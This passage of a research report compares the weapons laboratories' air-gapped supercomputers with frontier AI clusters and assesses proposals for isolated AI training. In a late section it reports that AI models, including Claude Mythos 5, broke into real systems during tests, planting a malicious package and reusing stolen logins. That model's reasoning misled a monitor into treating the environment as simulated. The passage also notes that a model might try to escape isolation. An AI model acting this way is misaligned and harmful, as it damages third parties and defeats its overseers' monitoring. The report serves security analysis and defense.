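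If malicious code could fill 16 megabytes of nonvolatile storage in the chips on each board, a thief would need 125,000 boards to carry out the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model, or about 31,000 if each weight were rounded to four bits. Stealing a model through a few failed boards a week would therefore be very slow, but someone who bought the whole retired cluster could in principle recover a complete copy of the rounded weights. A password or an encryption key would fit on a single board.

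A company protecting its own secrets doesn't have to follow NSA's rules. It could cut the power, rewrite every nonvolatile memory chip from a trusted copy and read the contents back before releasing a board. It would need the manufacturer's help, because malicious firmware could fake the result of a check that runs on the board itself. The company would have to keep any board too broken to check, unless the supplier agreed to examine it on site or give credit for destroying it. The company should negotiate these terms before it buys the accelerators, when it has more bargaining power.

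## El Capitan and Sierra compared with frontier AI clusters

El Capitan would need about a year to do the arithmetic used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). The largest AI data center of late 2026 could do the same arithmetic in about eleven days. Grok 4's training run is the largest known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing.

### Why supercomputer rankings mislead

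The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on 64-bit numbers (FP64), which carry about 16 significant digits. Physics simulations often need that precision because rounding errors build up over many thousands of time steps. AI training needs much less precision and mostly uses two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, though developers have begun to do part of the work in 8 bits. BF16 keeps only two or three significant digits but covers about the same range of magnitudes as a 32-bit floating-point number.

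Machines with similar TOP500 rankings can therefore differ greatly in AI performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. On Linpack, the TOP500's benchmark, Eagle reaches about 560 petaflop/s and Fugaku about 440. In 8-bit arithmetic, Eagle is almost seven times as fast, because Fugaku has no accelerators designed for low-precision arithmetic. China's LineShine has no accelerators either, so its 21% lead over El Capitan on Linpack is poor evidence of which machine would train a model faster.

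The list also omits many of the largest AI clusters. Entry is voluntary, and a company that runs Linpack takes its chips away from paying work and gives competitors information about its equipment. Only 27 new systems joined the November 2026 list, the lowest turnover in the list's history according to Xinhua. The headline of *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) points to AI data centers taking the new hardware. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the combined Linpack speed of all 500 machines grew by just 4.4% in six months.

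### Converting both machines to 16-bit speed

The conversion multiplies the number of accelerators by the peak 16-bit speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. AMD (2025) lists 980.6 teraflop/s in both FP16 and BF16 for El Capitan's MI300A chip. NVIDIA (2019) lists 125 teraflop/s in FP16 for Sierra's V100, which doesn't support BF16.

| | Sierra | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 17,280 | 44,544 |
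| 16-bit peak per accelerator (teraflop/s) | 125 | 980.6 |
| 16-bit peak of the machine (exaflop/s) | 2.16 | 43.7 |
| FP64 peak of the machine (exaflop/s) | 0.126 | 2.79 |
| 16-bit speed divided by FP64 speed | 17 | 16 |

AMD's data sheet also lists speeds twice as high for "sparse" matrices, in which a fixed share of the entries are zero. Large training runs don't normally use that feature, so the table omits those speeds.

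The chip counts are fairly reliable. El Capitan has 11,136 nodes with four accelerators each, or 44,544 in total. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 11,340,000 cores, which at 252 cores per chip implies 45,000 accelerators, about 1% more.

Sierra's speed is less certain. After subtracting the general-purpose processors' share, LLNL's published FP64 peak works out at 7.0 teraflop/s per accelerator, but NVIDIA lists 7.8 for this version of the chip. LLNL may have assumed a lower clock speed, in which case the 16-bit peak per accelerator would be nearer 112 teraflop/s than 125.

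### How long a training run would take

The time for a training run follows from a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or other chips, or while staff restart the run after a fault.

At 35% utilization, El Capitan would take about 76 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The full machine's 16-bit peak is 43.7 exaflop/s, so 35% utilization gives 15.3 exaflop/s, and 10²⁶ operations at that rate take 6.54 million seconds. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take ten times as long.

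| Utilization | El Capitan, 10²⁶ operations | El Capitan, 10²⁷ operations | Sierra, 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 133 days | 3.6 years | 7.3 years |
| 35% | 76 days | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 40% | 66 days | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 50% | 53 days | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |

Using TOP500's chip count would shorten El Capitan's 76-day run by less than a day. Using the lower of Sierra's possible speeds would lengthen its run from 4.2 years to 4.7. Halving utilization would have a much larger effect, doubling the time on either machine.

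There is no public record of a large language model being trained on all of El Capitan, so 35% is an assumption. It is close to the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs. El Capitan's result on another benchmark, HPL-MxP, which solves a system of equations mostly in low-precision arithmetic and then refines the answer, also suggests that 35% is reasonable. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s on it, according to ScienceBlog, or about 38% of its 16-bit peak. But training involves more than solving equations, and a first attempt on a new machine might do considerably worse.

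A developer could also train in 8-bit numbers, for which AMD lists twice the speed. At the same utilization, that would cut the 76 days to 38, but the actual saving would be smaller because some steps need more precision.

All these times assume that the training run uses the whole machine, so El Capitan would do no weapons work for 76 days, or for two years in the larger case.

Sierra was a leading AI computer when it was new, though it is very slow by these standards. Pilz and colleagues write that government machines such as Summit and Sierra dominated the ranks of the largest AI supercomputers in 2019. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which Sierra could have done in about five days at 35% utilization. The weapons program therefore had an isolated machine big enough to train a frontier language model at that time, although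 it had no reason to train one.

### The largest AI clusters of late 2026

Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by converting their computing power to "H100-equivalents". Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100-equivalent as 1,979 teraflop/s, the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 accelerator. El Capitan has 44,544 accelerators with almost exactly the same peak 8-bit speed, so it counts as about 44,000 H100s.

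By late November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis led Epoch AI's ranking with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

| | Sierra | El Capitan | Stargate Abilene | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 17,280 | 44,544 | about 403,000 | about 584,000 |
| H100-equivalents | about 1,100 | about 44,000 | 1,019,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Power (megawatts) | 7.4 | 34.8 | 824 | 1,246 |
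| Cost | about $125 million | $600 million | $31.2 billion | about $47 billion |
| Growth in computing power after first use | none | about 3% | 8 times in 13 months | 5 times in 13 months |
| Time for 10²⁷ operations at 35% utilization | 42 years | 2.1 years | 33 days | 23 days |

Several of these entries are estimates. Sierra's cost is scaled down from the roughly $200 million that Pilz and colleagues give for Summit, which had 27,648 of the same chips. Abilene's power and cost come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Its chip count is the sum of the 302,400 newer chips in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* and about 101,000 older ones, a number inferred from the computing power of the first two buildings.

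Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (August 2026) puts the cluster's cost at $35.8 billion and draws on a SpaceX filing that implies about 440,000 chips. The table scales that chip count up to match November's computing power. The cost in the table falls between Epoch's August figure and the $58 billion Epoch projects for early 2027.

The power figures also measure slightly different things. The figure for El Capitan is its peak demand, the figure for Sierra is its demand during Linpack, and the figures for the AI sites are the capacity available to the computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would not change the comparison much, because Abilene's capacity is 23 times El Capitan's peak demand and Colossus 2's is 33 times.

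El Capitan is small beside these sites, but its power efficiency is similar. It uses about 790 watts per H100-equivalent at its peak, while Abilene has about 810 watts available for each. El Capitan's purchase price was about $13,600 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $30,600 for Abilene. These figures aren't fully comparable, because El Capitan's excludes nearly $100 million for its building's power and cooling. Pilz and colleagues also suggest that public projects often get bigger discounts on hardware. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that buying for a classified network makes accelerators much more expensive.

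### How quickly El Capitan fell behind

When El Capitan was new, it was close in scale to the largest AI clusters. The table compares it with the record holders in Epoch AI's list and Colossus 2, using the latest figure for the latter.

| Date | El Capitan's status | Largest known AI site | Size (H100-equivalents) | El Capitan's relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Testing on the open side | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 44% |
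| March 2025 | Move to the classified side | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 22% |
| September 2025 | Start of classified production | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 15% |
| November 2026 | In production | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 3% |

El Capitan's size relative to frontier AI clusters fell by two-thirds in the year between open testing and official classified production. The air gap caused little of this decline. It happened mainly because AI companies kept building larger sites while El Capitan barely changed.

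El Capitan has 20 times the 16-bit speed of Sierra, Livermore's flagship six years earlier. That is a doubling about every 17 months, which is fast by ordinary standards. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list. At that rate, a twentyfold increase takes two and a half years.

Part of the gap comes from funding. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company-owned AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, while government and university systems grew 1.9-fold. Companies could raise their spending quickly because they expected to sell what they built. A weapons program depends on annual appropriations and needs only enough computing to assess the stockpile.

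Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If that trend continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest training run of late 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which El Capitan would need more than eight years to perform.

That extrapolation could easily be wrong, because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use and the growth has been uneven. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people and added to doubts about simply making models larger. Developers have since put more effort into other kinds of training.

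A developer can make up for a small machine by running it longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI credits longer training runs with about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, but a competitor who starts a year later may have better chips and training methods, and can still finish first. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, then by the end of a two-year run on El Capitan, rivals would be using 25 times as much computation as when the run began.

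### How the work differs

Large simulations and large training runs both use thousands of connected chips. In a simulation, each chip exchanges data with its neighbors at every time step. In training, each chip works on part of the model or the data, and the chips must combine their results before the next step. Both therefore need a fast internal network, and a single slow or broken node can delay or stop the whole job.

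The two differ most in memory. Each of El Capitan's chips can do 61.3 trillion FP64 operations a second but can read only about 0.66 trillion FP64 numbers from memory in that time. To keep the chip busy, a program has to do about 93 operations with each number it reads. Many physics programs do only a few, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

AI training consists largely of multiplying big matrices, which reuses each number many times. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations but involves only about 50 million numbers, including the answer, or about 2,700 operations per number. In BF16, the chip needs about 370 operations per number to stay busy.

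HPCG is a benchmark meant to resemble memory-heavy scientific programs. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists El Capitan at 17.41 petaflop/s, about 1% of its Linpack speed. Fugaku scores almost as much, 16 petaflop/s, with only a quarter of El Capitan's Linpack speed. A weapons laboratory therefore has good reason to choose a machine for its memory, while an AI company gets more from fast matrix arithmetic.

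Job sizes also differ. The three code demonstrations that LeGendre and Bertsch highlight used between 18% and 37% of El Capitan. The laboratory picked them to show that large unclassified jobs worked, so ordinary classified jobs may well be smaller.

Livermore's production figures suggest that many of its simulations need only a small part of El Capitan. If the machine can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution, each takes about 89 node-hours, or roughly four nodes for a day. A high-resolution problem takes about 1,570 node-hours, or 65 nodes for a day. In the 76 days El Capitan would need for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, it could do about 230,000 standard problems. The laboratory can divide the machine's time among many cleared users and stop or delay most of their jobs without losing months of work.

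AI companies use their clusters for much more than long training runs. Epoch AI counts research, training and inference in its estimates of the computing power developers use. Before a final run, researchers do many smaller experiments to choose the model's design, data and training method. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest site of late 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. El Capitan could complete about two in the same time, if GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

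Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If that ratio still holds, a leading run in late 2026 needs about 150,000 H100-equivalents, the equivalent of three to four El Capitans. An isolated cluster for final training runs could be much smaller than Colossus 2, though the company would have to run experiments and serve customers elsewhere.

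In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, such as fixing bugs in a program, software scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. While the accelerators run the model, many ordinary processors may also have to run the programs it writes, start fresh copies of test environments and answer its searches. A physics simulation usually runs from a prepared input file and doesn't need this supporting work.

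### Which differences matter for isolation

Number format and memory traffic affect which chips a buyer should choose and how fast those chips will run, but they don't affect isolation. The same chips do both 64-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and an air gap works the same way with either.

Scale affects isolation indirectly, because a site with 400,000 accelerators has about nine times as many to inspect, repair and eventually dispose of as El Capitan, and probably needs more people inside the boundary. A cluster could also outgrow a single campus. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, and expected power shortages to push companies towards spreading a training run over several sites. The isolated system would then have to include the links between those sites. The weapons laboratories have long-distance encrypted links, but they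 avoid splitting a single simulation between sites.

A company could load most of its external training data into an isolated cluster before training starts. Twenty trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up 80 terabytes, which a one-way link at 10 gigabits a second could carry in about 18 hours. Images and video would take longer. Fresh data is harder to supply, especially records of how customers use the model, because somebody has to keep bringing it in and checking it for hidden instructions or malicious code.

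Tools matter more, because some of them depend on the outside world. A company can copy programming environments, test software and a large collection of web pages into an isolated network, but not the live internet. A model that learns to search the web from a stored collection may do worse on real websites that change, fail or require a login. Isolation is easier for weapons designers because most of the information they need is already on the classified network.

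Serving customers conflicts most directly with isolation because either the model's weights or its answers have to leave the cluster. El Capitan's users, by contrast, can read their results on the classified side.

Ownership also complicates isolation. At Livermore, one contractor runs the computing center for one government agency. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use it. On a shared AI site, several companies would have to agree on who may enter, who controls the network and who can read the weights, and some of them compete with one another.

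The pace of expansion may be the hardest difference to accommodate. Livermore tests a complete machine on the open side, then moves it to the classified side once. At Abilene, workers began clearing land in May 2024, and the first building was running by late September 2025. More chips came into service that December and in May, September and November 2026. Each of the eight buildings has about 50,000 accelerators, slightly more than El Capitan. If Abilene had been isolated from the start, its operator would have had to test and connect new hardware four times in 13 months, in batches at least as large as El Capitan, while protecting the weights already there.

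## Applying the laboratories' practice to frontier AI training

Several groups have proposed training frontier AI on isolated computers, and their plans are detailed enough to compare with the weapons laboratories' practice. The groups have borrowed surprisingly little from the laboratories' supercomputers.

### What the proposals ask for

The best-known proposal is from RAND (2024), which interviewed more than 30 experts about protecting model weights and defined five security levels. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. At SL5, training and any research that needs direct access to the weights take place on a "completely isolated network". Several people must approve anything that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. At that rate, a thief would need 40 months to take the 2 terabytes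 of weights in a trillion-parameter model, or ten months after rounding each weight to four bits.

Customers would use copies of the model sealed in tamperproof hardware that could run and fine-tune it but never output its weights. RAND knew of no such hardware and judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 practical. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using models. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive weights. The outer network can join several sites through encrypted links, much as the weapons laboratories' networks do, but each enclave has to fit in one facility. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and programmers can't work there interactively.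 The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the RAND report, also proposes government sites. The Defense or Energy Department would start with small pilot centers that run finished models. Full-scale SL5 data centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

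| Proposal | Who would run the system | What it takes from the nuclear weapons program |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | An AI company, probably with government help | A military program for vetting people who work with nuclear weapons |
| Thiergart and colleagues | An AI company | No reference to a weapons laboratory |
| Nevo | A public-private partnership at a government-owned site | The way DOE's laboratories are owned and managed |

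None of the three uses the laboratories' classified supercomputers as evidence that isolated training would work. RAND's measures for its two highest levels and the task force's standard draw more on the rules for protecting intelligence information, possibly because those rules are public and the laboratories' site security plans are not.

The closest thing to an official comparison is *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, the federal standards agency. It compares AI data centers with supercomputers in general, not classified ones specifically, and builds on security guidance that NIST developed with national laboratories and others. In July 2026, NIST (2026) also scheduled a workshop talk titled "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?"

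The argument from precedent therefore has to be put together from its parts. It has four premises:

1. The laboratories run very large machines in isolation.
2. The isolation works.
3. AI training is similar enough to the laboratories' work.
4. The cost is bearable.

If all four are true, an AI company could train a frontier model in isolation too.

### Whether the machines are large enough

The laboratories run large isolated machines, but El Capitan has only about 3% of the computing power of the largest AI site. Size also makes repairs harder. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Under the task force's standard, only people with the highest level of vetting could enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. A site with 13 times as many accelerators as El Capitan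 might need 13 times as many repairs, all carried out under those rules.

An operator could reduce this problem by isolating only the part of a site that a leading training run needs, perhaps the equivalent of three or four El Capitans. Going from one El Capitan to four is a much smaller increase than going to a whole AI campus, though nobody has publicly shown that isolation works at that size.

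### Whether the isolation works

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed deeply about the highest security levels. Some thought Security Level 3, which has far milder measures, was enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The laboratories' record can't show which group is right, because the public might never hear of a successful theft and the known cases involve insiders.

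The better argument for isolation is that the alternative may not work. RAND does not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice can currently protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. If RAND is right, a company that wants protection from such a state needs isolation, though isolation alone isn't enough.

A company that copied the laboratories' air gap would still lack much of what supports it there, including staff with government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues call their own vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation, and leave open whether private vetting can ever be sufficient. Under their draft, the company's security chief can also certify its facilities, whereas DOE does not let a contractor accept its own security risks. They acknowledge that self-certification may not provide meaningful assurance. A company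 could probably fix both problems by working under a classified government contract, but it would then have to accept government control over who works there.

Unlike a weapons code, an AI model could also try to escape its isolated system. The draft standard treats such a model as a kind of insider threat but doesn't yet include measures designed for it.

### Whether AI training is similar enough

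Guo and Tomlinson divide supercomputers and AI data centers into the same four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone differs most, because an AI data center often has to answer requests from the public, serve several companies at once and exchange data with outside systems. A company could avoid most of these difficulties by not serving customers from the isolated cluster.

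The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls frontier training centers a distinct class of infrastructure because of the value concentrated in them. That value is a good reason to protect them more heavily, but it doesn't make isolation less practical.

The need to bring in outside data is a more serious objection. A one-way link keeps secrets in, but training data that crosses it can contain hidden patterns that later make the model misbehave. The task force's draft proposes holding all outside data in a separate staging area, screening it automatically and having people review suspicious items, but acknowledges that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The laboratories have not published a solution either, and their simulations depend much less on data collected from strangers.

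RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other packages. Securing or replacing them would take a very large effort. Livermore runs AI software behind an air gap, but it recommends the public build of PyTorch for El Capitan, so its experience doesn't show that such software could meet rules as strict as RAND's.

The comparison is weakest for training spread across several sites, because the laboratories avoid splitting a simulation between sites. Under the task force's draft, enclaves at different sites could not connect directly, and people would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted media. The draft suggests that sites might exchange updates once a day for some kinds of training, but says this may prove infeasible.

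### Whether the cost is bearable

Isolation seems to have added little to El Capitan's price, so the main objections concern people and speed. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that a company should let at most a few dozen people access the weights, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

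RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting research methods from the most capable states could require limits on remote work, travel and communication. AI researchers who dislike such rules can join a competitor more easily than weapons designers, who have very few other places to do their work.

Delay also does more harm to an AI company than to the laboratories, because the company has competitors. Nevo argues that an AI company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. As AI tools improve, researchers lose more by being cut off from them, though an AI company could at least run its own models on the isolated network.

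Supporters of isolation have partial answers. Nevo wants the country to develop the necessary tools now and decide later whether to use them. He suggests that the government could require or reward their use. RAND proposes restricted software interfaces that would let researchers work with a model but not copy it. The task force's draft allows quick experiments outside the enclaves, using code that has not gone through full human review.

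None of these answers measures how much slower the research would be. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a training program for AI safety researchers, lists the effect of an air gap on researchers' productivity as a topic to study. MATS's *Guy*, a profile of a task force engineer, describes the team's ongoing work with AI companies to build mock SL5 data centers, which could provide some evidence. Until there is such evidence, the weakest premise in the case for a company isolating its training alone is that the slowdown is acceptable. That premise would be easier to defend if every leading company had to follow the same rules.

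### Isolating one training run or the whole company

How strong the precedent is depends on how much of its work a company wants to isolate.

| What is behind the air gap | What remains exposed | Closest laboratory precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The final training run | Research methods, earlier models, and the new model once it is in service | A large simulation on El Capitan |
| All training, research and internal use | Any model the company sells | Weapons design on the classified side |
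| Customer service as well | The answers that customers receive | None |

Isolating only the final training run would be easiest, because the company could prepare the data and programs beforehand and fairly few people would have to work inside. But the protection would last only until the company moved the model to ordinary servers.

This option also leaves the company's methods exposed. RAND notes that research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, which makes them far harder to contain than weights. A competitor who stole the methods and had enough chips could train a similar model without access to the isolated cluster.

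Isolating all research would protect both the methods and the weights, but it would have nearly all of the drawbacks described above. Thiergart and colleagues choose this option because they are considering a situation in which AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They expect that a company's best model would then be more valuable for research inside the company than as a product, so the company could keep it on the isolated network and sell weaker models. The laboratories' practice also applies best to this option, since weapons designers use their results on the same network that produced them.

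There is no comparable example of serving a model to the public while keeping its weights isolated. RAND's sealed hardware might eventually make this possible. Otherwise, the company has to move either the weights or more answers than people can review out of the isolated system.

Nevo's pilots would start with models already trained elsewhere. Los Alamos has done something close to this by running OpenAI's o3 on Venado. Nevo also suggests using the pilot centers as emergency shelters for models found to be dangerous only after training. Moving a model there could prevent later theft of its weights, but would not help if someone had already copied them.

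### When a test environment was online by mistake

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests as simulated hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

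In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public Python Package Index, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the environment a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

A physical gap would have prevented all four break-ins, because the models would have had no route to their targets. Anthropic likewise believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A gap also works regardless of a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

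However, Anthropic already thought the tests were isolated, so it had also failed to check them properly. RAND's measures for Security Level 4 include a program inside the protected system that constantly tries to contact the internet. Such a program would probably have revealed the open connection before the first test began. Instead, Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. It did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August. To catch this kind of mistake, the laboratories require assessors to compare a machine with its security plan before it holds any secrets.

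The OpenAI case also shows how loosely people use the word "isolated". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), several OpenAI models broke out of an "isolated test environment". Since they reached Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, that environment can't have been air-gapped.

An air gap would not have made the models less reckless. On a closed network like Livermore's, such a model could still attack the storage system, other users' files or the computers that control logins. A company that put AI agents behind an air gap would therefore need strong barriers inside the network. Some tests also require an outside connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model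 again took unauthorized actions.

All of these incidents happened during testing, so they are only indirect evidence about training. But developers also train models by having them attempt tasks in simulated environments, where the same mistake could occur.

### Private data centers on Energy Department land

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. None is one of the three weapons laboratories, though Savannah River processes tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads.

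The offer shows that the government is willing to let AI companies use federal land, and it could help them get power and permits sooner. It doesn't make their computers classified or isolated, since a private data center at Savannah River could still be connected to the internet and serve ordinary customers.

Such a center would also need approved rooms, cleared staff, a security plan and a federal official's authorization to process classified information. A company that only wanted to protect its own weights could build an air-gapped center without those approvals, on federal land or elsewhere. A federal site might still help if the company could share the site's guards or hire cleared workers who live nearby. Nevo's plan would involve the government much more, because the government would own the data center and only vetted people needed to operate it could enter.
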